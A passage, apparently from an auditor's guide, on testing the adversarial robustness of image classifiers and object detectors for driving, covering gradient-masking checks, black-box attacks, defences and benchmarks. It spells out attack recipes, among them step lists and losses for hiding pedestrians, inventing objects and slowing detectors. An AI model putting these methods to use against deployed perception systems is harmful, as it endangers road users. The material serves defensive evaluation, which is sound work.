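*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls this a robustness–perturbation curve. Because each distance is an upper bound, the true curve is the same or lower. A curve also shows whether two models that score alike at one budget, as Durgule's clothing classifiers did, score differently at a larger one.

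Failed searches need to stay in the data, recorded as distances larger than any tried. If the auditor averages only the successes, a weak attack can seem to find smaller changes than a strong one. In Carlini and Wagner's comparison, for the hardest target classes, the average distance was 2.93 with a margin computed from probabilities and 6.03 with the same margin computed from logits. But the probability version succeeded in only 18% of cases, presumably the easy ones, while the logit version succeeded in all of them. The median is safer than the mean, provided that failures count as large distances.

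### When the curve is worth its cost

For 500 images, DDN or FMN with 1,000 steps takes 500,000 forward and backward passes and gives the whole curve. PGD with 100 steps and 10 starts takes up to the same number for a single budget, so testing five budgets could take five times as many. Carlini and Wagner's original settings of 20 × 10,000 steps would take 100 million passes for one target class per image. Cinà and colleagues cut Carlini and Wagner's attack to about 1,000 steps, and it still scored 96.0 on the undefended model.

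An auditor can also build a curve from a fixed-budget attack, as Cinà and colleagues did with Auto-PGD. They doubled or halved ε until they had one budget at which the attack failed and one at which it succeeded, then repeatedly tested the midpoint, using ten runs in all. This method did about as well as the specialised attacks, and better on the model with obscured gradients (see the table of scores).

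For segmentation, memory and run time can determine the choice of attack. Rony and colleagues report that computing one gradient on a full Cityscapes image takes about 22 GiB of graphics memory, and that running a 500-step attack on their largest model over the validation set takes about 24 hours.

If the requirement names one budget, a fixed-budget attack saves time because it can stop on each image as soon as the model fails, while a smallest-change attack keeps searching for the smallest change that causes a failure. The curve from a smallest-change attack is useful when the budget is still in dispute, when the auditor wants to compare two versions of a model, or when an authority might later set a different limit. Even then, it makes sense to run PGD at the budget that decides the verdict, because a few images whose smallest change found is just above the limit can decide whether the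 model passes.

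## Black-box attacks and checks that a test was strong enough

FGSM, PGD and the smallest-change attacks all need gradients, which the auditor cannot compute without the model's weights. If the supplier refuses to share the weights, the auditor can use transfer and query attacks instead. These also help when the auditor has the weights, because they can reveal that a gradient attack failed for technical reasons.

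### Transfer attacks

For a transfer attack, the auditor trains or downloads a substitute model, attacks it with full access and submits the resulting images to the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute that is as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data. If the supplier hardened a public detector, the original detector is a good first choice of substitute. The attack should also make the substitute wrong with high confidence, so PGD suits transfer better than DeepFool, which stops as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary.

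An attack can overfit to the substitute, much as a model can overfit to its training data. One remedy is momentum, where each step follows an accumulated gradient g instead of the current one:

g ← μg + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁, then x ← x + α · sign(g)

Directions that recur from step to step add up, while those that keep changing sign cancel out. Another remedy is to resize, shift or pad the image at random before computing each gradient, so that the attack doesn't depend on one exact alignment of pixels. The auditor can also attack several substitutes at once. Nguyen and colleagues describe a joint loss for detectors, which is a weighted sum of the losses on M models, with positive weights that sum to 1. They report that attacks computed on an ensemble work better on unseen detectors.

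A transfer attack can need only one query per image, but its failure is weak evidence of robustness. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, a white-box attack reduced a detector's score to almost zero, but perturbations generated on a version of that detector with a different backbone hardly affected it.

### Query attacks

If the target returns confidence scores, the auditor can estimate the gradient. The simplest way is to raise and lower one pixel value by a small amount and compare the losses. That takes two queries per value, or 12 million for a single gradient on a two-megapixel colour image. Natural evolution strategies (NES) instead shift the whole image along n random directions uᵢ:

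∇ₓL ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

With n = 50, each gradient estimate takes 100 queries, so a 100-step attack takes 10,000. The estimate is noisy because 50 directions cover only a tiny part of a space with six million dimensions.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating gradients. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes how the attack picks a square at a random position, changes the pixels inside it by the full budget and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the search moves from coarse patterns to fine ones. On ImageNet photographs, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier L∞ attack of this kind.

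Some interfaces return only the final decision, such as "pedestrian" or no detection. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already fools the model and moves towards the original in random steps, keeping only steps that still fool the model. According to Carlini and colleagues, the changes it finds are often about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but it needs many more queries.

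### What a refusal costs the audit

Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for black-box attacks to need more than 100,000 queries. Croce and Hein allow Square Attack 5,000 queries per image. These counts are not comparable with the 50 to 100 queries that Nguyen and colleagues list for Xie and colleagues' detector attack, because each of those queries also returns a gradient.

If the target processes 17 frames a second, the frame rate of the Cityscapes camera, 5,000 queries take about five minutes. On one device, a test of 500 images then takes 41 hours at 5,000 queries per image, or 34 days at 100,000.

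A failure found without the weights is as valid as any other, but the supplier's refusal to share them also weakens a pass, which then covers only attackers with the same access and number of queries as the auditor. Before accepting that limit, the auditor can ask to run the white-box attacks on the supplier's premises, or ask for an interface that returns input gradients without revealing the weights. If the supplier refuses both, the audit report should state the query limit next to the verdict.

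### When a failed attack looks like robustness

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked a YOLOv8 detector trained to find only stop signs. Random noise lowered its mAP to 70.49 and FGSM to 72.65, but Auto-PGD left it at 95.09. Auto-PGD was, however, the strongest of the four attacks they compared on the distance predictions of OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system.

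A working Auto-PGD attack should lower a detector's score at least as much as random noise of the same size. Chen and colleagues link its weak effect to the single-class task, but an unsuitable loss, a bug or a smaller budget could also explain it. Whatever the cause, an auditor shouldn't report 95.09 as the detector's score under a strong attack.

A common cause of such failures is gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can cause it. The gradient may be missing or wrong because the defence includes a step such as rounding. It may also change randomly between runs, or vanish or explode because the defence passes the image through a very long chain of computations.

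Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16. Values of 100 and 101 both become 96, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. But 105 becomes 112, so a change of five levels at the camera reaches the network as a change of 16. The defence therefore makes this pixel more sensitive, even though it stops PGD.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of them completely and one partially. They also list five warning signs:

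- A one-step attack finds more failures than a multi-step attack.
- A black-box attack finds more failures than a white-box attack.
- An attack without a budget limit doesn't succeed on every image.
- Random sampling finds failures where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget doesn't produce more failures.

Each sign is a result that contradicts how a working attack should behave. A white-box attack, for example, should do at least as well as a black-box one, because the attacker could always ignore the weights and run the black-box attack. But the absence of all five signs doesn't rule out gradient obfuscation. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that the signs don't capture every case and that researchers had wrongly begun to treat them as a sufficient test. They are mainly concerned with defences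 that inject random noise.

### A checklist in working order

Pintor and colleagues described six causes of failure, two of them previously unknown, and built an automatic indicator for each. The list below combines these with the advice of Carlini and colleagues and the warning signs above. It starts with the checks that can prevent a wasted run.

1. Attack an undefended version of the model with the same code. If the attack fails there, repair it.
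2. Compute the input gradient through the full pipeline for ten images. If any gradient is zero or the software returns an error, approximate the step that causes the problem.
3. Move each of the ten images by 100 tiny random amounts (an L2 length of at most 0.001). If the loss changes by 10% or more on average, average the gradient over many random draws.
4. Run the main attack on all images, keep the most damaging image from each run, and double the number of steps until the result settles.
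5. Look for images that fool a simplified copy of the model but not the full pipeline. If there are any, include the missing parts in the attack.
6. Remove the budget limit for ten images. The attack should now always succeed.
7. Run a one-step attack, random noise, a transfer attack, Square Attack and a decision-only attack at the original budget. Investigate every image on which one of them succeeds and the main attack doesn't.
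8. Raise the budget in stages and check that the number of failures rises too.
9. Design an attack against the specific defence, if there is one.
10. Count an image as failed if any attack within the budget succeeded on it.

For step 6, Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale can turn any image solid grey. If a hiding attack can't hide a pedestrian from the model at that budget, the attack is faulty. For the random noise in step 7, they suggest trying at least 10,000 samples per image.

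Step 10 can change the verdict. If two attacks each defeat 30 of 100 images, with 10 images defeated by both, 50 images have failed in total. Reporting either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 70% instead of 50%.

An alarm shows a problem with the attack but doesn't prove that the model is weak. When Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six published robust classifiers, the attack without a budget limit got stuck on at least two of ten images for every classifier. A clean checklist doesn't prove robustness either, since Carlini and colleagues expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy all of their recommendations.

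### AutoAttack as a minimum

AutoAttack packages several of these checks into a fixed test for classifiers. For each image, it runs:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes
- FAB, also for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries

AutoAttack has no settings for the tester to tune, so a supplier can't weaken the test by choosing bad ones. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

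Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test, and Pintor and colleagues' results show that it shouldn't be the only one. Against a defence that randomly transforms its input, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 12%, while an attack that averaged over the randomness reduced it to 0%. AutoAttack also doesn't fit most perception models without changes, partly because the DLR loss needs several classes. The auditor can keep the mix of attacks but has to replace the losses and define what counts as failure for the task.

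### Obstacles in a perception pipeline

A perception pipeline can mask gradients even if nobody meant it as a defence.

| Component | Obstacle | Approach in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-maximum suppression | It keeps or discards whole boxes | Attack the candidate boxes before this step, score the final boxes after it |
| Quantisation | Rounding has a zero gradient almost everywhere | Round normally, but treat the gradient of rounding as 1 |
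| Resizing | The software may run it outside the gradient calculation | Use a differentiable version and check that it gives the same image |
| JPEG compression | It rounds the image's frequency components | Compress normally and approximate the gradient |
| Random components | The gradient differs on every run | Average over many runs |

Non-maximum suppression removes low-confidence boxes, then boxes that overlap too much with a more confident one. An attack that uses only the surviving boxes gets no gradient from the removed duplicates that could replace them.

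Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to handle components such as quantisation and compression. The attack runs the real component to compute the output, but substitutes a similar smooth function to compute the gradient. If the component returns almost the same image it received, the substitute can be "output equals input". In the rounding example, the attack now receives a gradient at 100 and can climb past 104, where the rounded value jumps. BPDA usually needs extra steps because each gradient is slightly wrong. Using the substitute for the output as well makes the attack much weaker, because it then optimises against a different pipeline from the one being tested.

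Pintor and colleagues re-tested a JPEG defence that they had combined with another layer that distorts gradients. The defended network was 74% accurate on adversarial images that DeepFool had computed on the undefended network, but about 1% accurate against PGD with approximated gradients.

Expectation over transformation handles randomness by drawing several random settings at each step of the attack, computing a gradient for each and following the average. With 20 draws, a 100-step run takes 2,000 forward and backward passes instead of 100. Carlini and colleagues advise first fixing the randomness to one value. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the reason. For the final score, the auditor should run each attacked image many times with fresh random values and report how often the model fails, because even a model with a high failure rate can get a single run right.

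### Adaptive attacks

BPDA and averaging are general tools, but an adaptive attack has to tailor them to the defence being tested. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* re-examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already been tested with attacks described as adaptive. The new attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

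The successful attacks were simpler than those they replaced. They stayed close to plain gradient descent, included the whole defence where possible and dropped unnecessary loss terms. When a defence had many parts, defeating one or two of them was often enough. The paper concludes that nobody can automate this work, so an audit needs a person with time to study the defence. The supplier should therefore provide the defence's code, a version with the defence switched off and the results of its own failed attacks.

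### What to require for each kind of defence

Adversarial training changes only the weights, so an auditor can still use standard white-box attacks, but robustness may not extend beyond the attacks used in training. Chen and colleagues trained a stop sign detector on images with printed-style stickers, and its mAP under FGSM was only 40.78. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a detector trained against patches on stop signs. Stop sign patches without specially smoothed texture succeeded in 15% to 19% of frames, but patches on cars succeeded in 50% to 61%. An auditor should require tests with attack types, object classes and budgets that the supplier did not use in training.

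Input purification is meant to remove the attack before the network processes the image. Chen and colleagues cleaned attacked images with a diffusion model, which reduced OpenPilot's average distance error under Auto-PGD from 34 to 5 metres at close range. But they computed the attack without the cleaning step, so this was only a transfer test. Cleaning also took one to two seconds per image, which is far too slow for a moving car. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, a purifier called SAC cut the success rate of square patches on people from 59% to 12%, but had no effect on any of the four stop sign patches. The auditor should compute attacks with the purifier included, try patches of unfamiliar shape and texture, and measure the delay the purifier adds.

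An attack detector raises an alarm instead of correcting the output. The supplier has to show how often it misses attacks and how often it raises false alarms on ordinary images, across a range of thresholds. The adaptive attack must fool the perception model and the detector at the same time. One method is to make the model's internal features for the attacked image match those for an ordinary image from another class. Pintor and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one classifier with a rejection mechanism from 75% to 3% by running the attack longer and steering it away from rejection. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* acknowledges that adaptive attacks can bypass many detectors but reports segmentation results only for FGSM, which isn't enough evidence for an auditor to give a pass. The supplier should also explain what the vehicle does after an alarm, since an attacker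 might trigger alarms on purpose.

### Random ensembles: the case of AdROD

For every frame, AdROD generates ten slightly different detectors from random noise. Each detector receives a copy of the image with its pixels shuffled inside small blocks, in an order set by the same noise. The system then combines their bounding boxes with those of the ordinary detector. An attacker may know the whole design but can't know the noise for the next frame.

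Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or places its box badly. A patch designed for the ordinary detector succeeded on 72.8% of stop sign images without the defence and 19.5% with it. They then designed patches with knowledge of AdROD, averaging the loss over the ordinary detector and either two or ten generated ones:

| Attacker's knowledge | Generated detectors used | Success without AdROD | Success with AdROD |
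|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detector only | None | 72.8% | 19.5% |
| Also the generator | 2 | 62.1% | 25.7% |
| All components | 2 | 62.8% | 24.5% |
| All components | 10 | 23.4% | 16.9% |

The last row should worry an auditor because 16.9% can't be the most that an attacker with full knowledge could achieve. That attacker could use the original patch and succeed in 19.5% of cases. Wu and colleagues explain that it is harder to fool many detectors at once with one patch. That may be true, but the optimisation may also have stopped too early or used an unsuitable loss. Another attack, which also tried to make the generated detectors agree with one another, did no better.

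AdROD may well be robust to these patches, but the experiments don't establish that it is. An auditor could fix the noise, check that a patch can defeat ten unchanging detectors, and then gradually restore the randomness. Further runs could start from the original patch and use more steps. A black-box comparison would help less than usual because, according to Carlini and colleagues, randomised models are the most common kind on which gradient-free attacks fail.

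Running all ten detectors on every frame also slows an embedded computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. A faster mode runs them only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, so it can't help if the patch hides the object from the start. The auditor has to test the mode the vehicle will use.

### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a formal proof that no change within a stated set can alter the output in a stated way for a particular image. An auditor can combine these proofs with attack results to bound robust accuracy. If a method certifies 60 of 100 test images and attacks succeed on 25 of the others, the true robust accuracy on those 100 images is between 60% and 75%.

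ObjectSeeker is a certified defence against patches that hide objects. It runs the detector many times with masks over different parts of the image. If a mask covers the whole patch, that result can't depend on what the attacker printed. The guarantee therefore requires the detector to recognise the object from what remains visible, which is difficult if the patch is on the object itself. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ObjectSeeker reduced the stop sign patch's success rate only from 72.8% to 65.1%, and one kind of car patch succeeded 91.3% of the time with or without it. These failures are consistent with the proof, which applies only to images that meet its conditions.

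ObjectSeeker also took 96.6 times as long as the ordinary detector. The ordinary detector ran at 66.9 frames a second, so ObjectSeeker would produce one result every 1.4 seconds on the same computer. A car at 50 km/h travels 20 metres in that time.

The auditor should ask for the share of test images that the method certifies, the exact set of changes covered and the output that the proof protects. A proof that an attack can't hide an object doesn't rule out invented objects or wrong distances. Carlini and colleagues note that certificates for a set of test images don't cover other images, including the next frame a car's camera records on the road. A certificate also doesn't show that the model's output is correct. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which alters an image by more than the certified limit, in ways that are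 hard to see, and obtains a "spoofed" certificate for the altered image.

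## Attacks on object detectors

A detector proposes thousands of boxes and outputs the few that pass a filter. An attacker can change what the boxes seem to contain, where they lie, or how many of them reach the filter. The auditor chooses among these attacks according to which error is prohibited under the requirement.

### What a detector computes, and where each aim strikes

YOLOv3, a detector from 2018 that attack papers use very often, lays three grids over the image and predicts three boxes per grid cell, 10,647 in all. Each box has a position and size, a probability for each class, and an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, write out the training loss, which has one term for each of these outputs:

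- The objectness loss is −log(objectness) for boxes responsible for a real object and −log(1 − objectness) for all others.
- The position loss adds up the squared errors in the box's centre, width and height. It compares the square roots of width and height, so an error of five pixels costs more on a small box than on a large one.
- The class loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted class probabilities and the correct label.

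The detector then multiplies objectness by the highest class probability to get a confidence, and drops every box below a threshold, often 0.25. A box with objectness 0.6 and a "pedestrian" probability of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.54. An attacker can push it below the threshold by lowering the objectness to 0.27 or the class probability to 0.4. A hiding attack should therefore target the product rather than objectness alone, because lowering the class probability can also remove the box.

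Non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates among the remaining boxes. For each class, it keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit such as 0.45, and repeats this with the boxes that are left.

| Attacker's aim | Part attacked | Desired change |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | Confidence of every box around it | All fall below the threshold |
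| Invent objects | Objectness of empty boxes | Rises above the threshold |
| Mislabel an object | Class probabilities | A wrong class leads |
| Displace an object | Position, or the confidence of a badly placed box | NMS keeps the bad box and deletes the good one |
| Slow the detector | Number of boxes that reach NMS | As many as possible, with little overlap |

Some newer detectors, such as DETR and its relatives, use a transformer, a network built around attention, to output a final set of boxes directly. Nguyen and colleagues note that these detectors do not rely on NMS. An attack designed to overload NMS has nothing to overload in them, so the auditor should ask whether the detector uses NMS before choosing an attack.

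### DAG: attacking the class scores

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), the 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, works on class scores alone. Its target was Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector whose first stage proposes boxes and whose second stage classifies them. The attack runs as follows:

1. Raise the overlap limit of the first stage's NMS from 0.70 to 0.90, so that about ten times as many proposals survive.
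2. Keep the proposals that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and give its class a score above 0.1.
3. Draw a random swap of classes for the image, so that every "person" might become a "chair".
4. For all proposals that still have the right label, add up the gradients that raise the wrong class's score and lower the right one's.
5. Scale the sum so that no pixel value moves by more than half a grey level, add it to the image, and go back to step 4.

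With so many proposals, each new box in the altered image is likely to lie within a few pixels of one on which the attack has already fooled the detector.

DAG sets no limit ε on the total change to a pixel. It takes at most 150 steps of half a level each, so a pixel value could move by 75 levels, though the largest change in the paper's example stayed under 10. DAG picks the wrong class at random from a list that includes "background", so it sometimes makes an object disappear instead of mislabelling it. An auditor who wants to test only one of these errors has to choose the wrong class manually.

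### TOG: attacking the whole training loss

Chow and colleagues' TOG (targeted objectness gradient) attacks use all three loss terms. They adjust the image until the output matches a list of detections that the attacker has written:

x ← Project(x − α · sign(∇ₓL(x, desired detections)))

The hiding attack uses an empty desired list. No box is then responsible for an object, so the position and class terms drop out and every step lowers objectness across the image. The mislabelling attack uses a list of the original boxes with new labels, either the runner-up class or the least likely one. The attack that invents objects uses the original detections and reverses the sign of the loss, which raises the objectness of empty boxes but also damages the real detections. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) presents a later formulation that uses only the objectness gradient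 for hiding and inventing.

The attacks ran for 10 steps with ε = 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is 8 grey levels. The table shows the mAP of two detectors on PASCAL VOC photographs.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | SSD512 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43 | 79.83 |
| Hide all objects | 0.31 | 9.90 |
| Invent objects | 1.41 | 8.34 |
| Mislabel as the runner-up class | 4.58 | 2.22 |
| Mislabel as the least likely class | 1.73 | 0.77 |
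| Hide objects with one universal perturbation | 14.16 | 46.17 |

Even a short run of ten steps was enough here. Hiding real objects and adding false ones lowered mAP by similar amounts, so an auditor can't tell from the score alone which error occurred.

The universal perturbation is weaker because it is the same for every image. Chow and colleagues took eight hours to compute it, but could then apply it in 0.00136 seconds. The image-specific hiding attack took 0.37 seconds, during which a camera recording 17 frames a second would capture six more frames. Of the attacks in the table, only the universal one was fast enough for live video on their hardware.

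### Daedalus and Phantom Sponges: attacking the filter

NMS deletes a box only if it overlaps a more confident one. Suppose two square boxes are 100 pixels wide and their centres lie 20 pixels apart horizontally. Their IoU is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67, so NMS deletes one. If an attack shrinks both to a width of 20 pixels, they no longer overlap, so NMS keeps both.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Daedalus*, built an attack on this effect. It searches for a small change with Carlini and Wagner's method, but replaces the margin with a loss that makes boxes confident and tiny:

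average over boxes of (confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

Wang and colleagues also tried directly minimising the overlap between every pair of boxes. But YOLOv3's 10,647 boxes form almost 57 million pairs, and shrinking the boxes has much the same effect with far less computation. The attack raised the share of false detections to 99.9% and lowered mAP to 0.

Wang and colleagues attacked detectors they had no access to by computing the perturbation on several popular models at once. They had searched 1,696 detection projects on GitHub and found that 1,561 used one of seven models, many with the same downloaded weights. If a detector was built from public weights, attackers may therefore know more about it than the supplier realises, so the auditor should ask where the weights came from.

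In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) computed a universal perturbation to slow down YOLO detectors. Their loss has three parts. One raises the "car" confidence of weak boxes until they just pass the threshold, another shrinks the boxes so that NMS can't discard them, and the third preserves the detections of real objects so that nobody notices the attack. They trained the perturbation on 1,500 driving images and tested it on 500 others.

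Processing took 45% longer, and the detector still found 77% of the objects it had found before. The slowdown was larger in a video test, where the rate fell from about 40 to about 16 frames a second, just too slow for a camera that records 17. Random noise of the same size did not slow the detector. The weighting of the three parts sets the trade-off between slowing the detector and preserving its detections. Without the part that protects real objects, 19,200 boxes reached NMS, but the detector kept only 18% of its original detections.

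In the worst case Shapira and colleagues describe, each round of NMS removes only one box, so n boxes require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is quadratic in the number of boxes, not factorial as they state, but it still makes about 184 million comparisons for 19,200 boxes. A developer can cap the number of boxes that enter NMS, but phantom boxes might then crowd out real ones, so the auditor should run the attack with the cap in place and on the vehicle's own computer.

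### A common benchmark

These papers use different detectors, images and measures of success, so their results are nearly impossible to compare. Winter and colleagues therefore tested four attacks under the same conditions in February 2026. They used seven detectors trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, and attacked images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. They counted a detection as correct if its IoU was above 0.5.

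- CAA (context-aware attack) mislabels objects. It takes into account which objects tend to appear together and where, and uses two detectors as substitutes.
- EBAD (ensemble-based black-box attack on dense prediction) also mislabels objects with several substitutes. It repeatedly queries a victim model and uses the victim's loss to adjust how much each substitute counts.
- OSFD (object-aware significant feature distortion) works inside the network. It suppresses the features that matter most for an object and amplifies those around it, without aiming for a particular error.
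- Phantom Sponges invents objects, as described above.

None of the four attacks is designed to hide objects, because no recent attack of that kind had public code. This is a serious gap for the missed-pedestrian hazard, so an auditor who copied the benchmark would have to add a hiding attack, such as TOG's with its loss adapted to the detector.

Winter and colleagues left TOG out because it barely transferred, even between two implementations of YOLOv3. The untargeted version lowered mAP from 78.7 to 1.9 on the implementation it was computed on, but only from 75.8 to 59.5 on the other. The hiding version lowered mAP to 17.2 and 66.9, respectively. The same version had lowered the mAP of Chow and colleagues' YOLOv3 to 0.31, and Winter and colleagues do not explain the difference. An auditor who computes an attack on a public copy of "the same" model should therefore not treat the result as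 white-box.

AFOG, a recent attack designed for transformer detectors, altered images after they had been resized for the network. With changes of up to 30 grey levels, it cut DETR's mAP from 80.3 to 13.2. When Winter and colleagues resized the attacked images back to their original dimensions, mAP recovered to 66.6. They call the attack brittle, which is fair, but the result doesn't show that DETR is robust, because an attacker could include the resizing step when computing gradients.

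### Finding and naming, scored separately

mAP mixes up two abilities, so the benchmark adds two scores. AP_loc is average precision computed as if all classes were one. It asks only whether the detector found something in the right place, and false boxes lower it. The classification success ratio (CSR) is

CSR = objects found with the correct class / all real objects

CSR is not entirely independent of localisation failures, although Winter and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose a detector finds and correctly labels ten pedestrians. If an attack makes it label four of them as plastic bags, CSR falls to 60% and AP_loc doesn't change. If the attack hides four instead, CSR also falls to 60%, because the missing pedestrians stay in the denominator, but AP_loc falls too. The auditor therefore has to read the two scores together to tell these attacks apart.

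The figures for YOLOv3 distinguish the attacks well. Each figure is the fall in score relative to the score on unaltered images, and all the attacks were made with access to YOLOv3.

| Attack | Fall in AP_loc | Fall in CSR |
|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 19.5% | 51.0% |
| CAA | 52.1% | 67.8% |
| OSFD | 93.5% | 70.2% |
| Phantom Sponges | 10.1% | 11.4% |

EBAD mostly changes objects' labels, as intended. Under OSFD, the detector still finds and labels about a quarter of all objects, but its AP_loc is only 5.2, so false boxes probably cause much of the damage.

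Average precision understates the effect of Phantom Sponges. The metric ranks boxes by confidence, and the attack stops raising a box's confidence once it passes the threshold. Most phantom boxes therefore rank near the bottom, where they barely lower the score. If a requirement limits invented objects, the auditor should count false boxes at the vehicle's own confidence threshold.

One row of the AP_loc and CSR results is unusable because the figures for Mask R-CNN are identical in every column to those for another detector, FCOS. This is almost certainly a copying error. The mAP results don't have this problem.

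### Results for seven detectors

The table shows the relative drop in mAP. An asterisk marks attacks computed with access to that detector. Winter and colleagues computed the attack in each OSFD column on a different model. CAA and EBAD used ε = 30, and EBAD's victim model was YOLOv3.

| Detector | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD (YOLOv3) | OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | Phantom Sponges |
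|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 92.1%* | 74.5%* | 91.3%* | 70.4% | 67.3% | 16.0%* |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 95.7%* | 72.5%* | 90.7% | 95.7%* | 89.8% | 17.2% |
| FCOS | 78.9 | 41.2% | 39.0% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 88.7% | 18.8% |
| DETR | 80.3 | 54.7% | 53.9% | 89.5% | 93.4% | 89.8% | 18.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 86.9 | 15.8% | 17.1% | 85.5% | 77.6% | 99.4%* | 10.9% |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 10.6% | 12.1% | 84.3% | 70.2% | 76.1% | 19.1% |
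| DINO | 89.6 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 40.2% | 2.3% |

OSFD is the most worrying attack on object detectors. Adversarial images computed using only YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of every detector except DINO by at least 84%. A supplier therefore can't rely on keeping its detector's weights secret to protect it. OSFD is slow, at 44 seconds per image, but CAA takes about twice as long.

When each detector faced an OSFD attack computed on itself, two-stage Faster R-CNN lost slightly more performance than one-stage YOLOv3. This result does little to support earlier evidence, cited by Nguyen and colleagues, that two-stage detectors are harder to attack.

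DINO, a recent transformer detector, looks far more robust than the rest, and Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer detectors. Their text gives DINO's loss under OSFD as 27.3%, but its largest loss in their table is 40.2%, which leaves an mAP of about 54. That attack was crafted on Mask R-CNN, which in this benchmark uses a smaller version of DINO's backbone, the Swin transformer. Attacks evidently transfer better when the substitute model is similar to the target, and the benchmark didn't test a substitute closer to DINO than this one.

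The general claim about transformers also rests on DINO alone. DETR is also a transformer detector, and OSFD reduced its score by around 90%. Attacks made using the other two models reduced the score of Mask R-CNN, which has a transformer backbone, by 78% to 86%. DINO's size, its training or its backbone, which only Mask R-CNN shares, could explain its score just as well as its architecture.

More importantly, none of the attacks on DINO were computed on its own weights. The same was true of YOLOX, which lost only 11% to CAA, whereas the two detectors that CAA could access lost more than 90%. DINO's results therefore measure how well it resists an outsider using these substitute models, and they don't justify skipping the white-box test.

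### How large were the attacks?

The settings of 10 or 30 in these papers limit different things. In EBAD, ε limits the total change to any pixel value. In CAA it limits the change at each step, so the largest total change averaged 44 levels at a setting of 10 and 56 at 30. In Phantom Sponges it limits the change's L2 norm. Winter and colleagues set it to 70, and the largest change to a pixel value averaged 90 levels.

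L∞ is also a poor guide to what a person sees. Winter and colleagues compared it with LPIPS, which measures how differently a trained network represents two images and agrees better with human judgements than pixel distances do. Phantom Sponges changed pixel values by up to 90 levels but had an LPIPS of 0.23, lower than the 0.40 of EBAD, which stayed within 30 levels. The researchers judged that images below 0.2 look almost unaltered and those above 0.3 have visible flaws, but they did not test this on viewers. L2 length followed LPIPS much more closely than L∞ did, ranking only one pair of attacks differently.

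Their favourite example is less convincing. OSFD has the smallest L∞ change, 7 levels, but an LPIPS of about 0.2, nearly double that of EBAD with a limit of 10. They measured L∞ at the resolution where the attack ran, but the other metrics after resizing the images back. A VOC photograph is at most 500 pixels wide and high, so it has at most 750,000 colour values, and changing all of them by 7 levels gives an L2 length of at most about 6,060. The average they report for OSFD computed on YOLOv3 is higher, at 8,256, so resizing must have caused part of the measured change. A fair comparison would also need measurements on unattacked images that had gone through the same resizing.

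An audit report should give the L∞, L2 and LPIPS measured on the finished images, alongside the ε value given to the software. LPIPS varied widely between images, so an average can hide some plainly visible attacks.

### Does training on attacks help?

Winter and colleagues then trained YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN further on attacked images and tested them again. The table shows the mAP of YOLOv3. The last two columns show results under two attacks: OSFD computed on YOLOv3, and EBAD at its strongest setting, ε = 50.

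| Further training on | Unaltered images | OSFD | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Unaltered images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

Training on the mixture worked nearly as well against each attack as training on that attack alone, but it lowered mAP on clean images by 2.8 points. Replacing some attacked images with clean ones usually raised mAP on clean images by less than it lowered mAP under attack. For example, reducing the share of CAA images from 100% to 25% raised clean mAP by 2 points but lowered mAP under OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0.

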